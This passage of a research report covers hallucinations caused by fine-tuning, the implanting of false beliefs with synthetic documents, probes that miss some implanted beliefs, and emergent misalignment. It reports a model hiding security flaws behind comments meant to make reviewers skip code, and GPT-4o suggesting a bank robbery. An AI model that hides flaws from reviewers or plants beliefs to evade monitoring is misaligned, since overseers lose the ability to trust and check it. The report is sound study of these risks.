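### A habit of guessing

One explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view, partly because the model also got worse at types of question that were absent from the training data. For instance, a model trained on where places are could get worse at saying who founded a company. The effect was weaker on these new types of question, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 rather than −8.3.

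Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", defined formally as the single distribution of answers that, when used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples.

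In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, with half of the unfamiliar ones labelled B and the other half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the right answer. In another experiment, the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to training questions at random, the model gave that answer just as often on familiar test questions as on unfamiliar ones.

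Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, guessing was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly declined. Kalai and colleagues argued that grading encourages guessing, but did not include a comparison of this kind.

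Real instruction data give a similar result. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the human-written answers to 3,468 prompts into separate claims and tested the base model, Qwen3-4B, on each claim that required knowledge. It couldn't consistently recall 21% of these claims, so they had another model rewrite the answers without them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each version of the data and asked each resulting model for 500 short biographies. The model trained on the original data declined four times, and 36% of its claims were supported by evidence. The model trained on the rewritten data declined 252 times, and 56% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims halved, from 5,061 to 2,561, but these figures imply that unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000.

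The refusals were almost all about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated, as the guessing account predicts. However, the rewriting model could substitute a refusal if too little of the original answer was left, so training on the new data may also have taught refusal directly.

Another test used answers written by a larger model, which presumably contain more facts that the smaller model doesn't know. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass on a 13-billion-parameter model's answers gave 1,168 wrong answers, compared with 675 when trained on answers from a model of its own size. It also gave 1,185 more correct answers and said "I don't know" less often. Training on the larger model's answers seems to have made it more likely to answer, often correctly. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the number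 of wrong answers after training on the same-size model's answers ranged from 426 to 1,072 depending on the number of passes.

Guessing explains these results well because they mostly concern things the model never knew, but it doesn't so easily explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model lost 40 points on facts it knew well.

### Damage to stored facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to interference, in which learning new facts disturbs stored ones. The researchers count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy reached 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell to 78% as the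 model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They then tried to prevent the damage in two ways, first by freezing some of the weights. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%. When they trained only the feedforward layers, it learned 94% of the unknown facts and its accuracy fell to 78% again. In larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so they had to train only one type of attention matrix. Freezing seems to work simply by stopping the model from learning the new facts.

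The other method, *self-distillation*, lets the model learn the unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then continued on the full dataset, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the copy. The model learned 93% of the unknown facts and still got 91% of the test facts right. Penalizing changes to the weights gave much less protection. LoRA adapters, which researchers often use to plant falsehoods, also gave little protection, and accuracy ended at 81–83%.

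To find the mechanism, they taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all one million new facts in both cases, but it lost 39 points on real places when the new names resembled real ones and at most 4 when they were codes.

Partly scrambled names fell in between. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's representations of the made-up names with those of real cities. The average cosine similarities for four kinds of name were 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After 10,000 new facts, the losses for the same four kinds were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

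They explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has an internal representation, or key, kₓ, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. A matrix W stores the facts, and the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWkₓ. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it takes a training step of size η on a new fact with subject j and answer a. The score of answer y for an old subject h then changes by

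η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where ū is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote dot products. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similar the keys for Bergadena and Milan are. With enough such facts, Greece may overtake Italy. A random code has a key less like Milan's, so it does less damage.

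The account also predicts that facts are easier to lose if the right answer was only slightly ahead of the alternatives. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts, from 64% to 43%. They offer the theory as a guide to which facts are most at risk rather than as a way to calculate exact losses.

Kaplan and colleagues also argue that the random codes are evidence against the guessing account, since the model is trained on equally many unknown facts in either case. I think this argument is too hasty, because blind guessing depends on what the model treats as unfamiliar, and codes are easy to tell from city names.

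A model could learn to guess about codes without changing how it answers questions about cities. Stronger evidence comes from the model's representations of real places, which drifted by about 11% (measured as one minus cosine similarity) as it learned the name-like places, compared with 5% when it learned codes or when self-distillation protected it.

### When the wording takes over

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, so that they could control what the model knew. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them by further pretraining it on biographies. They used facts about half of these 2,000 people as the known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The unknown facts were about the remaining 1,000 people.

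A baseline model fine-tuned only on known facts answered 55% of the test questions about birth years correctly. When Dang and colleagues replaced the known birth years in the fine-tuning data with unknown ones, accuracy fell to 25%. Replacing each of the other three types of fact caused a similar drop for that type. Accuracy on the types that were still known mostly fell only slightly, and accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%. A few unknown facts lowered accuracy markedly if the data contained no known facts of the same type, but including known facts reduced the effect. An experiment with real facts gave the same pattern.

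The models trained on unknown facts also attended less to the person's name than the baseline did when they began their answers. Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, which substantially reduced errors on the affected type of fact and on the Wikidata questions. The change in attention is therefore probably part of the cause of the errors, though the penalty restricts much more than attention to names.

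A model that pays less attention to the name has to rely more on the rest of the question. To test this, Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then varied the question. The drop in accuracy depended mostly on the wording. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original wording and by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

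This mechanism shares features with both explanations. As in interference, training on new facts disrupts the use of old ones, but the result resembles a blind guess because the answer suits the question rather than the person. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, describes a similar 2024 finding by Ghosal and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led to generic but plausible answers even when the model had the relevant knowledge.

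The old facts also seem to survive. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a small set of known ones that made up 20% of the data. The model was almost as accurate on the test people as the baseline, and more accurate than when they shuffled the same data together. The final set contained nothing about the test people, so it can't have retaught those facts. Most likely the model still had them and the final training made them easier to retrieve.

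### What the explanations predict

If guessing causes side-effect falsehoods, they should closely resemble invented birthdays. Most should concern things the model barely knows, and they should vary when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. Internal signals of missing knowledge, such as the unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found, should be active. Teaching the model to decline to answer should prevent many of the errors.

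If interference is the cause, the model should make errors about familiar subjects, such as Milan, for which the known-entity features should still be active. The wrong answers should tend towards those in the new data, and may be quite stable. If the right answer is still stored, the nearest spontaneous counterpart is a failure of recall, like putting the Java Trench in the wrong ocean. Kaplan and colleagues allow that the answer may still be stored, and the recovery in Dang and colleagues' experiment supports this. If the fact is gone, the error is more like a wrong guess at a stranger's birthday, except that training has pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

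Interference may also cause some ordinary hallucinations. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish the errors they studied from those caused by gaps in pretraining knowledge. But a model also learns facts one update after another during pretraining, and many names resemble each other. Nothing in their equation rules out interference between facts learned then. This is an extrapolation, since they tested only fine-tuning.

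Either guessing or interference could explain the result of one of Gekhman and colleagues' remedies. They took a dataset of half known and half unknown facts and relabelled the unknown ones as "I don't know". With the original labels, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after long training. With the new labels, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, while the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. Under interference, the "I don't know" answers would push known facts towards a refusal instead of a wrong country.

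The two explanations are compatible. Guessing seems to best explain false claims about things the model never knew, while interference seems to best explain the loss of well-known facts. Only the first kind of error clearly resembles the guesses that Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Less artificial training

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset that contains facts only incidentally. They tested it on 229 factual questions that it had usually answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five. The net loss was about six questions, so this is weak evidence of lasting damage. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85%.

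*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models fine-tuned for science, none of them built to study falsehoods, with the general models they were based on. Each model wrote paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts, followed by references. When a survey article served as evidence, the scientific models' median score for factual support was 0.632, against 0.667 for the general models. With web search as evidence, the medians were 0.600 and 0.647. These differences are small, and the automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgements. One scientific model, designed to work with retrieved documents, did better than its base model in the web-search test.

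The result for invented references, a very ordinary kind of hallucination, is more convincing. The scientific models did worse in every pair, and when a person verified a sample of the automatic checks, about 90% were right.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that the scientific models were less confident internally but used more assertive language. This was true overall, but the three largest scientific models assigned higher average probabilities to their own words than their general counterparts did, so the pattern may not hold for larger models. The study also does not show that unfamiliar facts caused the errors, because the models differed in their training methods and data, and the study did not sort the scientific facts by what each model already knew.

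### Comparing new errors with old ones

None of the three main studies of side-effect falsehoods compares the new errors with those the model made before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues measure accuracy, which combines old errors with new ones. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly, which excludes the old errors. Dang and colleagues compare one fine-tuned model with another. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compare models before and after scientific training, but only by their scores, not their individual errors.

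Some of the data needed for a comparison already exist, because Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers from the base model. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. If a fine-tuned model gives Belmopan every time, training has made an old error more common. If it names a town from the new training data, fine-tuning probably caused the error.

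## Does a model come to believe a falsehood it was fine-tuned on?

When a model is fine-tuned on a falsehood, the main uncertainty is whether it believes the claim or merely repeats it. The best evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method used to make the cake model. By most measures, models come to believe plausible false claims taught this way, but beliefs that contradict basic knowledge are more fragile. However, the experiments compare these implanted beliefs with true knowledge, not with false beliefs that a model picked up in ordinary training.

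### How researchers implant a claim

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure step by step in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The procedure begins with a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues used one for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It contains made-up evidence: a 2018 discovery by a Dr Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%.

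A language model condenses the account into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks, and generates ideas for specific documents of each type. It then writes the documents, critiques them and revises them. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the next token of these documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as in pretraining. This training includes no examples of answering a user's question, so if the target model later gives the claim as an answer, it has generalised from documents to conversation.

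Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without these precautions, the model brought up the claim too often when asked about other things.

The documents need to be consistent more than they need to be realistic. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a drastic difference, but later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions worked no better than removing every name. When they added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something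 false, belief weakened only in the least plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues also tested more varied documents, keeping the total at 40,000 but generating them from a wider range of prompts. This made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks, but its direct answers about the claim hardly changed.

### Four degrees of plausibility

Wang and colleagues tested 12 false claims. Slocum and colleagues tested 24, which they sorted into four classes by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

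| Class | Number of claims | Example | What contradicts it in the model's earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | 5 | Assad's government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 | Nothing direct |
| Event before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real result |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
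| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They also compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model says, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that presented the claim as convincingly as possible, and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, leads to a new answer. Each edit stores one short association, so they broke every universe context into single-sentence claims.

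Slocum and colleagues could predict well whether SDF would work on a claim from how likely the model found it beforehand. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much less informative. Implausible claims also needed more text. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but kept growing beyond that for the egregious claims.

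### Does the model use the claim?

A model that believes a claim should act on it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences, and rough numerical estimates. For the cake claim, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They used a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to classify each response as fitting the false version or the true one, and discarded ambiguous responses.

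SDF and prompting passed most of these tests, though results on the practical tasks were weaker for egregious claims. Direct editing largely failed. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the SDF model proposed modelling "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" and cited Dr Marconi's research. The edited model also suggested looking at Fibonacci price levels, but only as an ordinary technical analysis tool that real traders use. The SDF beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

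The effect on related beliefs may be weaker in small models. A follow-up experiment taught three egregious claims to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each claim, the experimenter wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, and used a truth probe to estimate the probability that the model represented each statement as true. The table gives the average probabilities before and after training.

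| Claim taught | Claim itself, 3B | Related statements, 3B | Claim itself, 8B | Related statements, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tips for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Results of arithmetic depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

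In the 8B model, only training on the arithmetic claim clearly changed how the model treated related statements. In the 3B model, training on each of the three claims did so, but the model's treatment of unrelated statements changed too, so part of the effect may be general disruption. Some of the related statements also follow only loosely from the claim. For example, a model could fully believe in the dwarf planet and still reasonably doubt that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

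The effect of fine-tuning on opinions fades in a similar way. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training models on liberal and conservative conversations shifted their answers less as the questions moved away from the training topics, but it still had some effect on a separate task measuring gender bias.

### Does the belief survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said that voters had defeated it. When asked to find the falsehood in a passage containing the claim, the SDF model disputed a detail of the resulting abortion ban and did not flag the result of the vote. It also held its position through a four-turn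 debate in which Claude pointed out supposed contradictions.

Kansas is a fairly easy case, because a model can't work out from first principles how a state voted, whether its belief about the vote is true or false. The gravity claim is a better test, and there the belief was less secure. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they showed the model a true and a false account side by side and asked which was more likely, it chose the true law of gravity. Belief on this test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

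A model can even act on a claim that it rejects when asked to consider it. Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. When they then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments. Yet it nearly always recognised the claim as false when shown it alongside the true account.

Longer reasoning barely changed the model's belief in the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and encouraged it to look for contradictions while it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F, so the true temperature was still available to the model but fine-tuning had outweighed it. The model rarely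 switched from true to false either, which suggests that some of this stability is just a tendency to stick with its first answer.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. Implanted belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But when Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a search result supporting the false account, its belief in the true account fell by a similar amount for most types of claim. The implanted beliefs were therefore not unusually easy to dislodge. Search results seem to outweigh what the model learned in training, whether that was true or false.

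They also tested whether the model was only pretending to believe the false claims. They wrote scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm, and compared the SDF model with a model prompted to pretend. The prompted model largely dropped the subtle claims and those about events before its training cutoff, while the SDF model kept them, so the SDF model was probably not pretending to believe these claims.

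### What ordinary truth probes show

Behaviour may not reveal everything a model represents, so both teams also used truth probes. Wang and colleagues built their probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. They averaged the activations for the true statements, subtracted the average for the false ones, and used the resulting direction to classify new statements. This probe was 95% accurate on simple claims about cities and numbers. Slocum and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant.

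To test an implanted claim, the researchers attached either the true or the false answer to multiple-choice questions and had a probe classify each as true or false. They counted the model as believing the claim only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) scored highly by this measure on most claims, except the most egregious. The probe had never been trained on implanted claims, so this is decent evidence that the model represented them much as it represents ordinary truths.

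However, prompting also scored highly. The probe classified the prompted model's statements much like the SDF model's, even though a prompted model readily abandons the claim when challenged. The simplest explanation is that the probe partly detects what the current context presents as true. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with the warning about false fine-tuning, the scores fell further for prompting than for SDF. A probe reading is therefore more informative when researchers check that it holds in a different context.

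Fine-tuning can also change probe readings in general. In the follow-up with small Llama models, training the 8B model on a false claim reduced the gap between the average probe scores for simple true and false statements from 0.88 to 0.67–0.78. Training on either of two sets of neutral dialogues left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. So part of the change in a claim's score may come from the type of text used in training rather than from a change in belief.

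### A probe that learns from implanted claims

An ordinary truth probe might miss a sign that appears only in implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained an "adversarial probe" on examples that include implanted claims with their correct labels. If the model's activations retain any common sign that such claims are false, this probe could learn it.

The experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. It also included 20 topics that had not been implanted, for a total of 60, each with true and false statements. The probe was trained on 59 topics and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated for each topic. The implanted true claims are an important control because, without them, the probe could do well by treating anything learned from synthetic documents as false.

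The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training set, it caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events. SDF evidently leaves a mark on what it implants, whether true or false, and a probe can use that mark unless its training penalises this.

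Only the most plausible claims escaped detection, probably because they conflicted least with what the model had already learned. A model taught a false law of gravity has also learned the correct one from countless textbooks and worked problems, and some trace of that conflict may remain in its activations. For an event after its training data end, the model has seen no report of the true outcome. In many of these cases, the original model had also assigned the false version a higher probability, because Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy real events, which tended to be surprising.

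They describe the claims that escaped detection as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. This is too strong, because the experiment shows only that one type of probe, trained on 59 topics, did not find a direction that worked on a 60th. Training on more topics or using a nonlinear classifier might work better. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test: fine-tune the model itself to tell its implanted beliefs from its true ones and see whether it still fails. The probe experiment also used a fairly small model and left out the ordinary web pages to save computing power.

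The model may still believe a claim that the probe catches. A probe can separate two groups of beliefs using any consistent difference between them, including the order in which the model learned them or the wording of the documents. To see what their probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues trained a similar one and broke down its direction with a sparse autoencoder. Some of the features this probe used could well reflect disbelief, since they respond to false statements or, in one case, to physically impossible scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light.

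But other features respond to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise far more often than web pages did, so the probe may be detecting claims that were described as surprising. The implanted true claims control for this only if their documents used such words as often. That seems doubtful, since a writer has more reason to call an inverse cube law surprising than an inverse square law.

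### True knowledge as the benchmark

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like genuine knowledge from pretraining. This suits their aim of finding out whether developers could reliably change what a model believes. But it leaves out the comparison that matters most for spontaneous falsehoods, which is between an implanted falsehood and one the model already believed from pretraining. No experiment by Slocum and colleagues or by Wang and colleagues includes a falsehood of the second kind.

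The omission wouldn't matter if models represented their misconceptions exactly as they represent true knowledge, because an implanted belief that resembled true knowledge would then resemble a misconception too. Models may represent errors that nobody has disputed this way. They may not do so for popular misconceptions, because a model that has also seen corrections may represent the claim as true in some contexts and as a well-known myth in others.

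An appendix by Slocum and colleagues comes closest to a natural comparison. One of the features that their adversarial probe associated with falsehood responds to conspiracy theories and unproven conditions, including the claims that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and that nuclear bombs don't exist. In most of the example texts, the assistant rejects the theory. The feature therefore appears to mark claims that the model treats as widespread but unsupported, which is almost the opposite of a misconception. A test set of famous myths could easily contain many claims that the model repeats in some contexts without believing.

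Another worry is that machine-written documents might teach a model in some unusual way. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared real news articles about events after the model's training data ended with synthetic documents about the same events, matched by total length. The two sets were about equally effective. But all the claims were true, and both sets focused on a few chosen events. Repeating the experiment with real articles that repeat a false claim would come closer to how a misconception forms, although it would still be narrow fine-tuning.

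### Closer to a misconception than to a guess

On the available evidence, a guess is a poor stand-in for an implanted belief. Unlike the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 guessed, which changed between answers, an implanted belief leads to much the same answer in recipes, code and estimates. The model can also supply supporting details and defend the claim when challenged. There is therefore little reason to expect that teaching a model to decline when it lacks information would work on the cake claim.

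Misconceptions and implanted beliefs also have similar causes, since both come from many varied documents that assert something false. SDF worked about as well without credible sources as with them. If pretraining is similar, a false claim that is common on ordinary websites could become a belief even if the most authoritative sources reject it. This is an extrapolation, since the documents in the SDF experiment all agreed.

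Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) differs in several ways from how a model ordinarily forms a misconception. Experimenters remove contradictions from the documents, so an implanted belief is probably more stable than a misconception learned from a mixture of claims and corrections. The model also sees an unusually large amount of text about a single claim for such a short period of training.

The order of training also differs. A misconception forms during pretraining, before the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant, and some of that fine-tuning may correct it. SDF usually starts with a finished assistant that has already learned the truth. Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on mathematics did not weaken implanted beliefs, but mathematics data doesn't contradict false claims about cakes. Fine-tuning on a broad mixture of factual questions would be a more realistic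 test.

These differences affect which implanted claims are the best stand-ins for spontaneous falsehoods. Popular misconceptions are mostly general claims about how things work, so in content they are most like the subtle class, which includes the claim that children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. But the adversarial probe could detect that class. The claims it missed were all about particular events, on which the model had little or no contrary information. Their best spontaneous counterpart may be an obscure error that every source has copied, such as a wrong founding date for a small town. So the finding that some implanted beliefs look just like knowledge may well apply to such errors, but it is weak evidence about popular misconceptions, such as the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

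## What happens when a model is trained to say what it still represents as false?

Training on synthetic documents can lead a model to believe a false claim, but other fine-tuning teaches it to state the claim while leaving its earlier knowledge largely in place. In this report's terms, the model is then lying. Such training can also change how the model behaves on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later experiments produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on answers that were merely false. One possible cause is the conflict between what the model says and what it represents as true.

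### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this idea with questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They asked a model for wrong answers, then had it make each answer worse three times in a row. A second model scored how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level-1 answer was Madrid, a level-3 answer was London, and a level-5 answer had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The scale is rough, since London is no more wrong than Madrid, but the two ends clearly differ.

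They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, separately on each level and, as a control, on correct answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model open-ended questions on other subjects. After training on mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and stronger than 0.7 on a second set, associated with the UK's AI Security Institute. General knowledge declined only slightly, so the training had not simply damaged the model's overall abilities.

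After training, different measures of the model's belief no longer agreed. Its free-form answers to new questions were about as wrong as the ones in its training data. But in multiple-choice questions, it still gave the true answer a higher probability. A truth probe separated true answers from wrong ones less well the more extreme the training had been. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

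The probe result fits this explanation poorly. By the probe's measure, the models trained on the most absurd answers came closest to treating them as true, yet they were the most misaligned. Only the multiple-choice results suggest that these models were stating what they disbelieved. The levels of absurdity also differ in more than disbelief. A model that learns to say the Eiffel Tower is floating in the sea may be learning to give perverse answers in general.

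### Surviving belief in 12 facts

A second experiment used less absurd claims, the 12 false facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught in two ways. The training answers came either from a model told to assert the falsehood or from one given a coherent story in which it was true. Each claim contradicted something the model in training clearly believed. One claim was that Remain had won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The researchers removed the instruction or story before fine-tuning, so the model in training saw only questions and answers. Many of the questions were ordinary, such as a Londoner's request for help planning a weekend in Paris.

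To measure how much of the original belief remained, they ran new statements through a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (T − F)/s

where T is the average score of statements of the true fact, F is the average score of statements of the taught falsehood, and s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If T is 3, F is 1 and s is 2, the surviving belief is 1, meaning that the truth still outranks the falsehood by one standard deviation. At zero the two are level, and below zero the falsehood has overtaken the truth.

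Among the models taught by instruction, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the second set. The model taught a falsehood about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

Even with only twelve facts, chance is an unlikely explanation for the relationship in this model, but its strength on the second set is quite uncertain. If the facts are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.86 to 0.99 for the first correlation and 0.35 to 0.93 for the second. The correlation also doesn't show that surviving belief causes misalignment. A pretraining corpus mentions the largest ocean far more often than a recent prize winner, so belief about the ocean should be harder to dislodge. But a false claim about the ocean is also more absurd, and that absurdity could be the cause instead.

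Comparing the two datasets avoids this problem because the fact stays the same. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the coherent story caused less misalignment than the instruction for all 12 facts. On the second set of questions, it caused less for 11 facts and the same amount for the other, a claim about mitochondria. If neither dataset were worse than the other, a result of 12 out of 12 in this direction would occur about once in 4,096 tries. Most models trained on the story also had a surviving belief below zero. For some facts, however, including Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize, the difference in misalignment was tiny.

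This is better evidence that belief matters than the correlation is, though the datasets also differ in wording. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with 89% accuracy, or 60% on a fact it had not seen. The model that wrote the instructed answers was acting as a deceiver, and that role may have affected its style. Misalignment also rose more slowly with surviving belief in the models trained on the story, so something besides surviving belief must affect the result.

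### When subtle errors do more harm

OpenAI researchers had earlier found nearly the opposite effect of wrongness in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling somebody never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

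Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either subtle or obvious errors made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. On average, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. If the main cause were the model's disbelief in what it was trained to say, the obvious errors should have caused more.

The scoring may explain part of the conflict. The OpenAI team counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so the test excluded some of their strangest behaviour.

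The model may also represent a subtle error as false. GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors on request, so it could presumably recognise many of them. By contrast, the mildest mathematics answers in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment might contain only a careless slip. The two studies may cover different parts of the same scale.

The harm a falsehood could cause may matter too. Plausible bad medical advice is dangerous because somebody might follow it, whereas cartoonish advice can be taken as a joke. A false claim about the largest ocean hurts nobody, so how false a claim is may matter more when the facts are harmless.

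The OpenAI team's analysis of the models' internal activations gives this last explanation some support. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Training on obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtle errors tended to activate one for understatement.

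Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This could also explain the result with the coherent story, because a person who consistently describes a world in which Remain won seems mistaken rather than dishonest, unlike someone who asserts it in bad faith. Belief would then matter because it affects which kind of speaker the model learns to imitate. Neither study tests this combined explanation.

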